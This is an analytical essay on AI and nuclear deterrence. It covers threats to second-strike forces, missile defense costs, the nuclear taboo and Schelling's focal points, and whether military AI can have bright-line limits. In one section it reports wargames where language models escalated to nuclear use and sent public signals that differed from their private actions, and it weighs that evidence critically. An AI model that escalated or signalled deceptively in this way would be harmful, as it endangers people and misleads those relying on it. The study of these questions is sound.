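An attacker might leave some weapons intact if it could stop the order to fire them. The American NC3 network includes more than 150 systems, among them warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or aim at satellites, but Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible method and the hardest to assess. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he thinks attackers could use software flaws to confuse or delay it, and cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find such flaws. A delay of minutes or hours would give the attacker more time to hunt for the remaining weapons.

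Software cannot reach some parts of the network. Countries have buried command bunkers up to 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Nuclear-armed states also use several separate networks with different software and frequencies, and they can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

An attacker would have trouble knowing whether its malware worked. Testing it on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack, so the attacker would have to build a model of a network that its owner keeps highly secret. Keeping the malware in place for years would also give the owner more chances to find it.

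Even an attack that killed a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to fire. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think that a country afraid of losing its leaders might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires unless someone regularly cancels it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) These measures would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

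### Intercepting what survives

Missile defenses would only have to stop the missiles that survived the first strike, but existing defenses could not do that reliably. Pimpale puts the accuracy of the 44 American interceptors at 55%. If crews fired one interceptor at each of 44 warheads, about 20 warheads would get through.

Pimpale proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that 7,800 space interceptors for Golden Dome would cost about $720 billion over 20 years. At that rate, 100,000 would cost about $9 trillion over the same period. If AI made them ten times cheaper, they would cost about $46 billion a year, which a superpower could afford.

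But most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. The Congressional Budget Office's plan needs 780 satellites for each missile it can engage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, puts the number at more than 1,600 for one North Korean solid-fuel missile. At those rates, 100,000 interceptors could engage about 60 to 130 missiles launched together. That is far too few to stop an intact Russian arsenal, but it might be enough to stop the missiles left after a first strike on Russia.

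A different problem for ground-based interceptors is that warheads can travel among decoys. AI might learn to tell them apart by their heat and radar signatures, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, and rivals can hide that data or stage misleading missile tests. Suppose a $1 million missile releases one warhead and ten indistinguishable decoys. Even at $100,000 per interceptor, firing two at each object would cost $2.2 million, so the missile would again cost less than the defense against it.

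A country could also avoid the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reportedly travel thousands of miles to an enemy coast. A government could smuggle a bomb into a rival's territory before a war. And a constellation of 100,000 satellites would take years to build, during which the countries it threatened would see it going up.

### Time and certainty

The two sides differ mainly over how much time the defender would have to respond. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could gain the ability to disarm its rival in two to five years, and could defeat countermeasures faster than the rival could invent them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that many countermeasures are simple, and that armed forces take years to test and adopt new systems even when the technology arrives suddenly.

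They agree with him that very fast progress could leave a country exposed for a time. The country might not know it was exposed, because it could see thousands of new satellites but not new software that extracted more from images its rival already had.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, arguing that a nuclear arsenal gives a country time, but that this helps only if the country can use the time to improve its own AI and forces. On this view, China would probably keep its ability to retaliate because it has a strong AI industry. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no AI industry, so it might hold out for years while falling steadily behind. Smaller nuclear powers would be more vulnerable. Distinguishing between countries in this way seems more useful than giving a single answer for all nine nuclear states, though the argument assumes that the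 simple countermeasures will eventually stop working.

The two sides also differ over how certain a leader would need to be. Suppose advisers tell a president that an attack has a 95% chance of destroying all the submarines, the same chance of destroying all the mobile launchers, and the same chance of destroying the silos before they fire. The chance that all three succeed is about 86%. If a missile shield would stop the retaliation nine times out of ten when something survived, the chance of escaping retaliation rises to 98.6%. With the values used earlier, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, the president would need to be more than 99% sure, so 98.6% is still slightly too low.

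The president would also have to believe the advisers. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine and launcher in another country, so the 95% figures would come from simulations. If the simulations shared a mistake, such as leaving out a countermeasure nobody knew about, all three parts of the attack could fail together. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

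Some officials set a lower standard than most academic specialists, who, according to Winter-Levy, think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little because the other 10% would still be devastating. US policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that thinks this way might find an imperfect AI advantage worth having. In the earlier example, a government that expected to lose 200 cities by waiting would need to be only about 79% sure of success, so the president's 98.6% would be more than enough.

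### How belief alone can be dangerous

A government might start a war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that the rival would never have gained. Suppose the government expects to lose 300 units in a war fought now, 1,000 if its rival later becomes able to disarm it, and nothing if that never happens. To minimize its expected losses, it should prefer war now if it thinks the rival has more than a 30% chance of succeeding. This calculation depends only on what the government believes, so a mistaken belief can lead to war as easily as a correct one.

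Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that if AI improves gradually, a country that is behind can expect to have time to respond, and it loses more by attacking than by waiting. If it expects its rival to gain a sudden, decisive advantage, it has a stronger reason to act first.

Such beliefs are often wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. Intelligence agencies could eventually count bombers and missiles. They can estimate the size of a rival's data centers, but they will find it much harder to know what the AI inside can do, let alone how well it would work in a war.

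A worried government would probably prepare before it attacked anyone. Pimpale expects it to build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning, and threaten its rival's satellites and AI industry. Winter-Levy worries that some measures that protect a retaliatory force also cause accidents. Mobile launchers that drive faster crash more often, and officers authorized to launch on their own might misuse that authority.

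Fear could also lead governments to trust AI too much. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A state that feared a sudden attack might be more tempted to automate its early warning. The software would have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to use, and officers might come to trust it so much that nobody would question an alarm the way Petrov did in 1983. But Horowitz doubts that many armed forces would go that far, since they test their systems carefully and dislike losing control of them. Good warning software might even help by detecting a launch sooner and giving leaders more time to think.

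### Nuclear weapons as a limit on AI power

If nuclear states can still retaliate, their weapons will limit what even the most advanced AI power can force on them. Winter-Levy says that the outcome of a crisis between nuclear states depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run greater risks. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power and still have little influence over its most important decisions. AI might widen these gaps without enabling the stronger side to dictate to a nuclear-armed rival.

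Nuclear weapons deter only the most serious threats. Russia could invade Ukraine despite the American arsenal because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States, and a nuclear threat over it would not have been believable. Goldstein and Salib think a country far ahead in AI could win many wars of this kind. If China had that lead, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

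An AI power could also weaken a nuclear rival gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes deniable attacks on industry, propaganda aimed at a country's leaders, and a series of demands that are each too small to justify nuclear war. These are salami tactics with better tools, and they would be risky. A leader might tolerate several demands and then use nuclear weapons over the next, and nobody could predict which demand would provoke that response.

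Existing nuclear arsenals may prevent a country with advanced AI from conquering a nuclear rival, but they do not stop either country from using AI for intelligence, targeting or cyberattacks, or in wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

### How AI behaves in simulated crises

Besides its effects on weapons, AI might change how crises unfold if leaders use it for advice or let it act for them. The evidence for this comes mostly from war games.

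*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame about a conventional crisis in East Asia. Human players commanded forces that included many autonomous systems, and they signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy those systems had. The speed of the machines led to escalation that nobody had intended. This single exploratory game, played before today's language models existed, showed one way that such escalation could happen but could not show how likely it was.

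*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, had language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers. It ran 21 games, 329 turns in total, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

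The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated its severe choice to the maximum. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of games without one.

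Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack, and only 18% of the time after tactical nuclear use or worse. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had greater nuclear capability than its rivals on average but lost every game against them, because they had come to predict that it would not use its weapons. This fits the view that a threat requires a visible willingness to use weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

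These results are weak evidence of how often AI would escalate in a real crisis. Each model played a side only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the difference between 86% and 64% is three cases. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. He also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable, which probably encouraged some of the reckless behavior. No people played the same game for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models and national security experts faced the same crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive.

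Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but signals include alerts and posturing as well as attacks. The commentary from AI Frontiers is therefore misleading when it says that Payne's models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

The commentary's main objection is that no leader would let AI make such a decision. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making. This is a good reason not to read Payne's games as forecasts of AI launching missiles, but it is less convincing when AI only gives advice. The commentary argues that leaders are unlikely to follow AI against their own judgment,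 but a leader under pressure may not have formed a judgment yet. Advice about an alert or a conventional strike could also bring a crisis closer to nuclear war, even if no one asks the AI about nuclear weapons.

### Automated nuclear threats

A government might give a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons because leaders are known to be reluctant to launch them. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to make sure it could retaliate. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider whether an aggressor could use automation to make a threat credible when it would otherwise look like a bluff.

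A survey experiment presented members of the British parliament and the general public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. Theories of commitment predict this result, since a leader who has given up the choice cannot decide against attacking at the last moment.

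The experiment tests how people react to an automated threat, not whether a government would make one. Survey respondents may also be more willing to back down than ministers with an ally under attack. In a real crisis, Russia would have to trust the system and convince NATO that it existed and that nobody could switch it off. The system would have to distinguish aid to Estonia that should trigger a launch from aid that should not. NATO might send intelligence, ammunition, a few advisers or an armored division, and if the system wrongly treated one of these as a trigger, it would start a nuclear war that neither side had chosen.

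## The clear boundary around nuclear use

In the Estonian scenario, Russia would have to decide beforehand how much Western aid was too much, and NATO would have to guess that limit. Nuclear use is much harder to dispute, because a country either has or has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a war, and both sides would soon know.

The amount of damage does not explain why the boundary around nuclear use is so clear. American incendiary bombs killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo on one night in March 1945, probably more than the atomic bomb killed at Nagasaki. The Davy Crockett, an American battlefield nuclear weapon of the 1960s, could explode with the force of about 20 tons of TNT, roughly a thousandth of the Nagasaki bomb. In 2017 the United States dropped a conventional bomb on Afghanistan with a force of about 11 tons. Leaders do not treat these last two weapons as near equals, even though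 their explosive force is similar.

### Limits that both sides can find

Some strategists in the 1950s argued that small nuclear weapons were just another kind of artillery, so there was no reason to treat them differently. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling rejected this conclusion, though he accepted most of what they said about the physics. Enemies who want to keep a war limited can rarely negotiate the limits while they fight. Each has to guess what restraint the other will observe, knowing the other is guessing too. A limit holds because both sides expect it to hold, and because each fears that if it breaks they may not find another.

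Many limits in war have no physical basis. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases on the Chinese side of the Yalu River, though the land just across it in North Korea was much the same. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), describes how Chinese pilots also respected this boundary. Aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that the raids could count as coming from North Korea.

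A focal point is a solution that people converge on without having agreed to it, because it stands out to all of them. Two people who have to meet in New York and cannot contact each other might both go to the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. Other places would work just as well, but each person expects the other to think of that one.

Schelling suggested an exercise to show how this applies to nuclear weapons. Several people, without communicating, each write down a limit on nuclear use, such as a limit on the size of the weapons, the targets or who may use them. They win a prize only if they all write the same limit. He predicted that anyone who chose a complicated limit would find few partners or none. If two people choose at random among 20 reasonable limits, they match 5% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of writing "no nuclear weapons at all", they match at least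 64% of the time. Schelling did not claim that the exercise proved which limits would survive a real war, where the two sides also want to win.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to poison gas in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. "Some gas" could mean gas only against soldiers, only in defense, or only after a warning. Suppose two armies settle on gas against soldiers only, and the wind carries a cloud into a village. One army may call it an accident and the other a violation, and both may be sincere. A rule of "no gas" avoids that dispute. Numerical limits have a similar problem. If an enemy accepts ten nuclear explosions, it is hard to explain why it should go to war over the eleventh, so any such limit is vulnerable to salami tactics.

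### Poison gas in the Second World War

European governments expected gas to be used in the Second World War. It had killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First, and in 1939 British civilians carried gas masks. The main European powers had accepted the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war, but several had reserved the right to retaliate in kind and kept large stocks of gas to do so. In 1942 Churchill threatened to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet army. Roosevelt promised similar retaliation the next year. In December 1943 German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and destroyed an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas killed dozens of servicemen and an unknown number of civilians.

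Germany did not use its nerve agents against the Allies, even though they were far deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had. German chemists had discovered these agents, and German factories produced about 12,000 tons of one of them, tabun. But German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too, and by 1944 Allied bombers could reach every large German city. In July of that year, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany, and they advised against it.

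Schelling says in his lecture that gas went unused in the war, but this is true only of the fighting between armies that could retaliate with gas. Japan used gas many times against Chinese troops, who had little means of retaliating, and hardly ever against Americans. A few years earlier, Italy had sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians despite having accepted the Geneva Protocol. Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, away from the battlefield, so it is hard to believe that moral scruples kept its leaders from using gas against the Allies.

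The rule "no gas" was equally simple in Ethiopia, China and France, but armies kept it only where breaking it would have led to gas attacks on their own side. Iraq later did the same, gassing Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s but not the American-led coalition in 1991. The rule's simplicity helped enemies coordinate, but the rule seems to have needed a threat to enforce it.

### Three explanations of nuclear non-use

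If nuclear weapons had followed the pattern of gas, somebody would probably have used them by now against a country that could not retaliate. But the United States lost a war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan without using them, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands. Schelling points out that restraint in such wars had a different motive from restraint between the superpowers, which feared each other's missiles.

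A government might hold back because it finds the rule itself useful. In the earlier example, an attack brings a gain of 10 and suffering nuclear retaliation brings a loss of 1,000. Even if the victim could not retaliate, the attacker may suffer in a later war if its use of the weapon makes other countries more willing to use theirs. An increase of one percentage point in the chance of a future nuclear attack on the attacker would cancel the whole gain. This calculation involves no moral feeling, and a leader who cares only about winning the present war can ignore it.

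Others emphasize the nuclear taboo, the shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong or unthinkable, whatever the military gain. A leader who fully shared this belief would rule out nuclear use without making the calculation. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the fullest case for this explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers the term "tradition" because he thinks states hold back largely to protect their reputations and could abandon the habit if the stakes were high enough.

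The explanations differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | Would it restrain an attack on a country that cannot retaliate? | What might change after one successful use? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Only if a nuclear-armed ally might retaliate for it | Little, since the other side's weapons are still there |
| Usefulness of the rule | Yes, if the attacker cares about later wars | A great deal, since nobody could rely on the rule any more |
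| Nuclear taboo | Yes | Hard to say, since the horror might strengthen the belief |

### The Korean War

The Korean War began in June 1950, when the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. China and North Korea had none. Watts's 2013 report, *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, gives the main Soviet bomber of the time, the Tu-4, a combat radius of only 820 nautical miles. No Soviet bomber could strike the continental United States and return home until late 1955. Soviet aircraft could still have attacked Japan or the crowded port of Pusan, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe, but American leaders faced little threat of nuclear retaliation at home.

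American leaders seriously considered using the bomb in Korea. In late November 1950, after a huge Chinese offensive had driven back the American-led forces, President Truman told reporters that he had always been actively considering its use. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge him against it. (In his lecture, Schelling places this visit several months too early, during the retreat to Pusan.) In April 1951 Truman authorized the transfer of nine atomic bombs to the air force in the Pacific, in case the war spread.

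Tannenwald finds several reasons why Truman did not use nuclear weapons in the Korean War. American commanders saw few good targets in Korea and wanted to save a limited stock of bombs for a war in Europe. They also worried that an ineffective attack would make the bomb less frightening. Allied governments objected, and officials expected outrage in Asia if the United States used the bomb on Asians a second time. Truman had also come to regard the bomb as a weapon of terror, unlike any other. Tannenwald argues that the military reasons alone cannot explain his decision, and that a taboo was just beginning to form.

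President Eisenhower was less inhibited, at least in what he said. At a meeting in February 1953, he suggested using tactical atomic weapons on Kaesong, a sanctuary of 28 square miles set aside for the armistice talks. Watts reports that Communist forces had used the arrangement to mass troops and supplies there. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unwise even to raise the idea with allies. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted to break down what he called the "false distinction" between atomic weapons and all others. That October he said the government had to find some way to "remove the taboo".

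Dulles saw a need to remove the taboo, which suggests that it had some effect. But he and Eisenhower could discuss nuclear use quite freely, so it was probably not yet unthinkable for them. Because of the armistice of July 1953, Eisenhower never had to decide, and nobody knows what he would have done if the Korean War had continued.

The rule's usefulness does little to explain restraint in Korea either. Schelling did not recall the American government or public worrying much at the time about setting a precedent. Korea shows that a nuclear power can refrain from using the bomb even when it has little fear of nuclear retaliation, but the United States had so many reasons for restraint that the case does not show which mattered most.

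The precedent mattered more to later presidents. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used nuclear weapons against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Soviet restraint in Afghanistan in the 1980s looks more like the result of a true taboo. Schelling never read or heard any public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat there. He also wondered whether, if President Nixon had used nuclear weapons in 1969 or 1970, during the Vietnam War, Israel would have resisted the temptation to use them when Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal in 1973.

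### What people say in surveys

In August 1945, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. Approval has since fallen a long way, which might mean that Americans have accepted the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Researchers have tested this by asking people about hypothetical new wars.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave several hundred Americans a story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack had only a 70% chance, about 39% did, and when it had a 45% chance, about 51% did. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because it might lead other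 states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This suggests that they saw the rule against nuclear use as useful, rather than nuclear use as unthinkable.

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) tested a scenario with higher stakes in a 2015 survey of a few hundred Americans. The United States was fighting a ground war in Iran and expected to lose another 20,000 soldiers if it marched on Tehran. It could instead try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad. About 56% preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war. When the expected death toll was 2 million, about 48% still did. In another version, where conventional bombs would kill 100,000 civilians, 67% preferred the bombing. The gap between 67% and 56% suggests a weak aversion to nuclear weapons as such, but so few people read each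 version that part of the gap could be chance.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports similar results from experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American military deaths rose.

These surveys asked Americans about attacks by their own country. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider instead asked how the United States should respond to attacks on it. They varied the means of attack separately from its effects. People were considerably more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after an air strike that did the same harm. This supports Schelling's view that people draw lines between kinds of weapon and not just between amounts of damage. It also means that an attacker who chose the right means might do serious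 harm without provoking the usual response.

The implications for leaders are less clear. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and they built their own experiment around Donald Trump's remarks about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Americans' attitudes can also shift with the arguments in press reports, so a president preparing to use nuclear weapons might be able to win the public over. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, calls the evidence on public attitudes impressive but contested.

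The surveys suggest that public opinion would not reliably stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons. They don't show whether a president would want to, because a president, unlike a survey respondent, would have to give the order, answer to allies and live with the result. Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of Cold War wargames in which American officials and officers played the leaders, and found them reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Those games were also hypothetical, but the players were much closer to the people who would decide.

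### Hard cases

Very small nuclear weapons weaken the practical reasons for respecting the boundary around nuclear use. The newest American nuclear bomb has a setting of about 0.3 kilotons, around a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It is accurate enough to destroy many targets at that setting, and an attack on a remote base might kill very few civilians. Supporters of such weapons say that a president needs them to answer a small Russian attack, since a threat to respond with a huge attack would not be believable. Opponents reply that a president is more likely to use a weapon that does less harm.

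The neutron bomb raised this problem in the 1970s. It was a small weapon that killed mainly by radiation and did comparatively little damage to buildings. As Schelling recounts, critics feared that leaders would be tempted to use it where they would never use other nuclear weapons, and that this would open the way to using larger ones. President Carter postponed production, and President Reagan had some built but never deployed them in Europe.

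In 2013 Watts warned that the taboo was growing weaker, partly because Russian doctrine included using a few very small nuclear weapons to end a conventional war. Russia has since fought a long war in Ukraine and made many nuclear threats, but has not used a nuclear weapon. This is some evidence that the taboo is stronger than he thought, though fear of the American response may also have restrained Russia.

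Using a small nuclear weapon would cross the line as plainly as using a large one, and it is unclear where the two sides would stop afterwards. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy that if he had to use nuclear weapons, he should use them to signal resolve and not to gain military advantage. The historian Francis Gavin tells the story in Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, objected that the Soviets might mistake the signal for a full-scale attack and launch everything they had. His objection fits Schelling's own theory rather well, because no use at all is a focal point and limited use as a signal is not.

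Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, such as China's DF-26 and Russia's Iskander, create a different problem. Radar can show that such a missile is coming but not what is inside it, so it is clear whether the attack is nuclear only after the warhead lands. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile of this kind, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro without a nuclear warhead, and warned the United States about half an hour beforehand. A government that can absorb a first strike can wait to see whether there is a nuclear explosion, but one that relies on launch on warning may have to decide whether to retaliate before the warhead lands.

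A country can also endanger its enemy's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. The satellites and radars that warn of a nuclear attack may also help in a conventional war, which makes them tempting targets. Both Russia and the United States have said that they might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks on their nuclear forces or the systems that support them. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Russia may have judged the damage tolerable, or seen that Ukraine was not preparing a nuclear attack. Its declared red line left Russia to decide how much damage to which radar was too much, and an attacker can easily misjudge such a line.

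### What makes a line bright

Any use of a nuclear weapon crosses the line, so a government does not have to decide how much use to tolerate. A red line that depends on the extent of the damage lacks this advantage, as the radar at Armavir shows.

A violation is also easy to detect. Satellites, seismometers and radioactive debris would reveal even a small nuclear explosion, usually within minutes or days. The attacker can usually be identified too, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and radar can often trace a missile back to its launch site. A smuggled bomb would be harder to trace.

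Both sides have to recognize the line, although they don't have to say so. In the 1960s the Soviet government officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs there. Schelling took this spending as a tacit admission that both sides might fight without nuclear weapons and had a strong interest in keeping any war non-nuclear.

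The line against nuclear use grows stronger each time a government passes up a chance to use nuclear weapons. It is very hard to create that kind of precedent by announcement, as Eisenhower's government found when it tried to weaken the existing one by declaring nuclear weapons as available as other munitions. A newly declared limit on AI would start without that history. Precedent can also be lost quickly. Schelling thought the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in a limited war might disappear the first time somebody used one.

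## Whether military use of AI has any comparable boundary

A government that wanted to deter military use of AI would first have to say which uses it would punish, and that limit would have to be about as hard to dispute as the one on nuclear use. Four fairly obvious candidates are no military use of AI at all, no weapons that select and attack targets without human approval, no AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and no AI-enabled attack on a rival's nuclear forces.

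A limit is not a bright line if two governments could still disagree about whether someone had crossed it when each could see everything the other's armed forces do. Governments see much less in practice, but assuming full visibility tests how clear each limit is.

### Any military use of AI

"No AI" would be a less clear limit than "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that people can disagree about whether a given technology counts as AI. They compare a ban on military AI to a promise in the late 19th century to fight without industrialization. States did restrict particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, but no army could have given up everything made in factories. Much military AI also has little to do with weapons. For example, software that predicts when a truck's engine will fail makes an army more effective and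 is also useful to a delivery company.

An agreed definition would not restore this line, because armed forces have already crossed it too often. In 2017 the US defense department started Project Maven, which used software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video because analysts could not watch all of it. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of its employees protested. Other companies took over, and Maven grew into a system that combines many kinds of data and suggests targets to officers. In February 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

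Military use of AI has since become routine. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million American defense personnel used the GenAI.mil platform within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. A January 2026 defense department strategy aims to give AI models to all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. A few months later, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the military was using "every tool of AI" in its war against Iran, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. China is also adopting AI for military use, and RAND (2026) describes its armed forces as focused on integrating AI into kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it.

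The American raid on Venezuela shows how hard it would be to punish a particular military use of AI. On January 3, 2026, US forces bombed sites around Caracas and captured the president, Nicolás Maduro. About six weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude model in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir. Claude's role is not publicly known. It might have summarized documents or helped plan the attack, and a rival would probably regard these two uses very differently. Any government angry enough to retaliate for the raid would have been just as angry if the planners had used no AI.

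### Weapons that attack without human approval

A narrower limit would apply only to autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets using sensor data and a stored target description. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

Some autonomous weapons are much older than modern AI. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because people would react too slowly. The Israeli Harpy, a drone in use since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar that switches on. A ban on every weapon that attacks without human approval would include both. Governments could exempt weapons that are defensive or that attack only objects, but they would have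 to agree on what "defensive" and "only objects" mean. The Harpy, for example, targets radars but may also kill the soldiers operating them.

It is also unclear how much human approval is enough. In April 2024 the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told them a person often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, though the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

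If the officers' account is right, one person could have approved the entire list, including some 3,700 people the system had marked by mistake, in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Because a person still approved each attack, the army would have complied with a rule requiring human approval, though someone who thinks approval has to involve judgment would say it had broken that rule thousands of times.

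In Ukraine, both sides have a strong reason to build drones that can work without an operator, because jamming cuts the radio link between operators and drones. Many drones now let the operator lock on to a target from a distance and then steer themselves for the last few hundred meters. Some may carry out attacks without an operator. In 2023 a Ukrainian company told *New Scientist* that its Saker Scout drone had done so a small number of times. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself.

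These claims come from a manufacturer and an enemy, and neither shows who or what chose the target in a particular attack. In an earlier case, a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone in that mode. A News notes that public information often leaves the degree of human involvement in an attack unclear. Someone has probably crossed this line already, but the first instance is unknown, unlike the first use of the atomic bomb.

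### A drone that loses its operator in stages

Consider an army that starts with an ordinary remote-controlled attack drone and improves it step by step.

| Stage | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flies the drone into the target | Keeps the drone stable |
| 2 | Picks a target and locks on to it | Steers the last 500 meters |
| 3 | Approves or rejects each proposed target | Finds targets and waits for approval |
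| 4 | Has ten seconds to veto each attack | Finds targets and attacks unless vetoed |
| 5 | Does the same for 20 drones at once | Same as stage 4 |
| 6 | Can veto only while the radio link works | Attacks without waiting if the link fails |
| 7 | Sets an area and a type of target before launch | Everything else |

Almost everyone would say that a person controls the drone at stage 1 and that it is autonomous at stage 7, but it is hard to say where the change happened.

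The operator isn't always in control at stage 2, even though he chooses the target. If smoke hides the tank he chose and the drone locks on to a truck next to it instead, the software has chosen what to attack.

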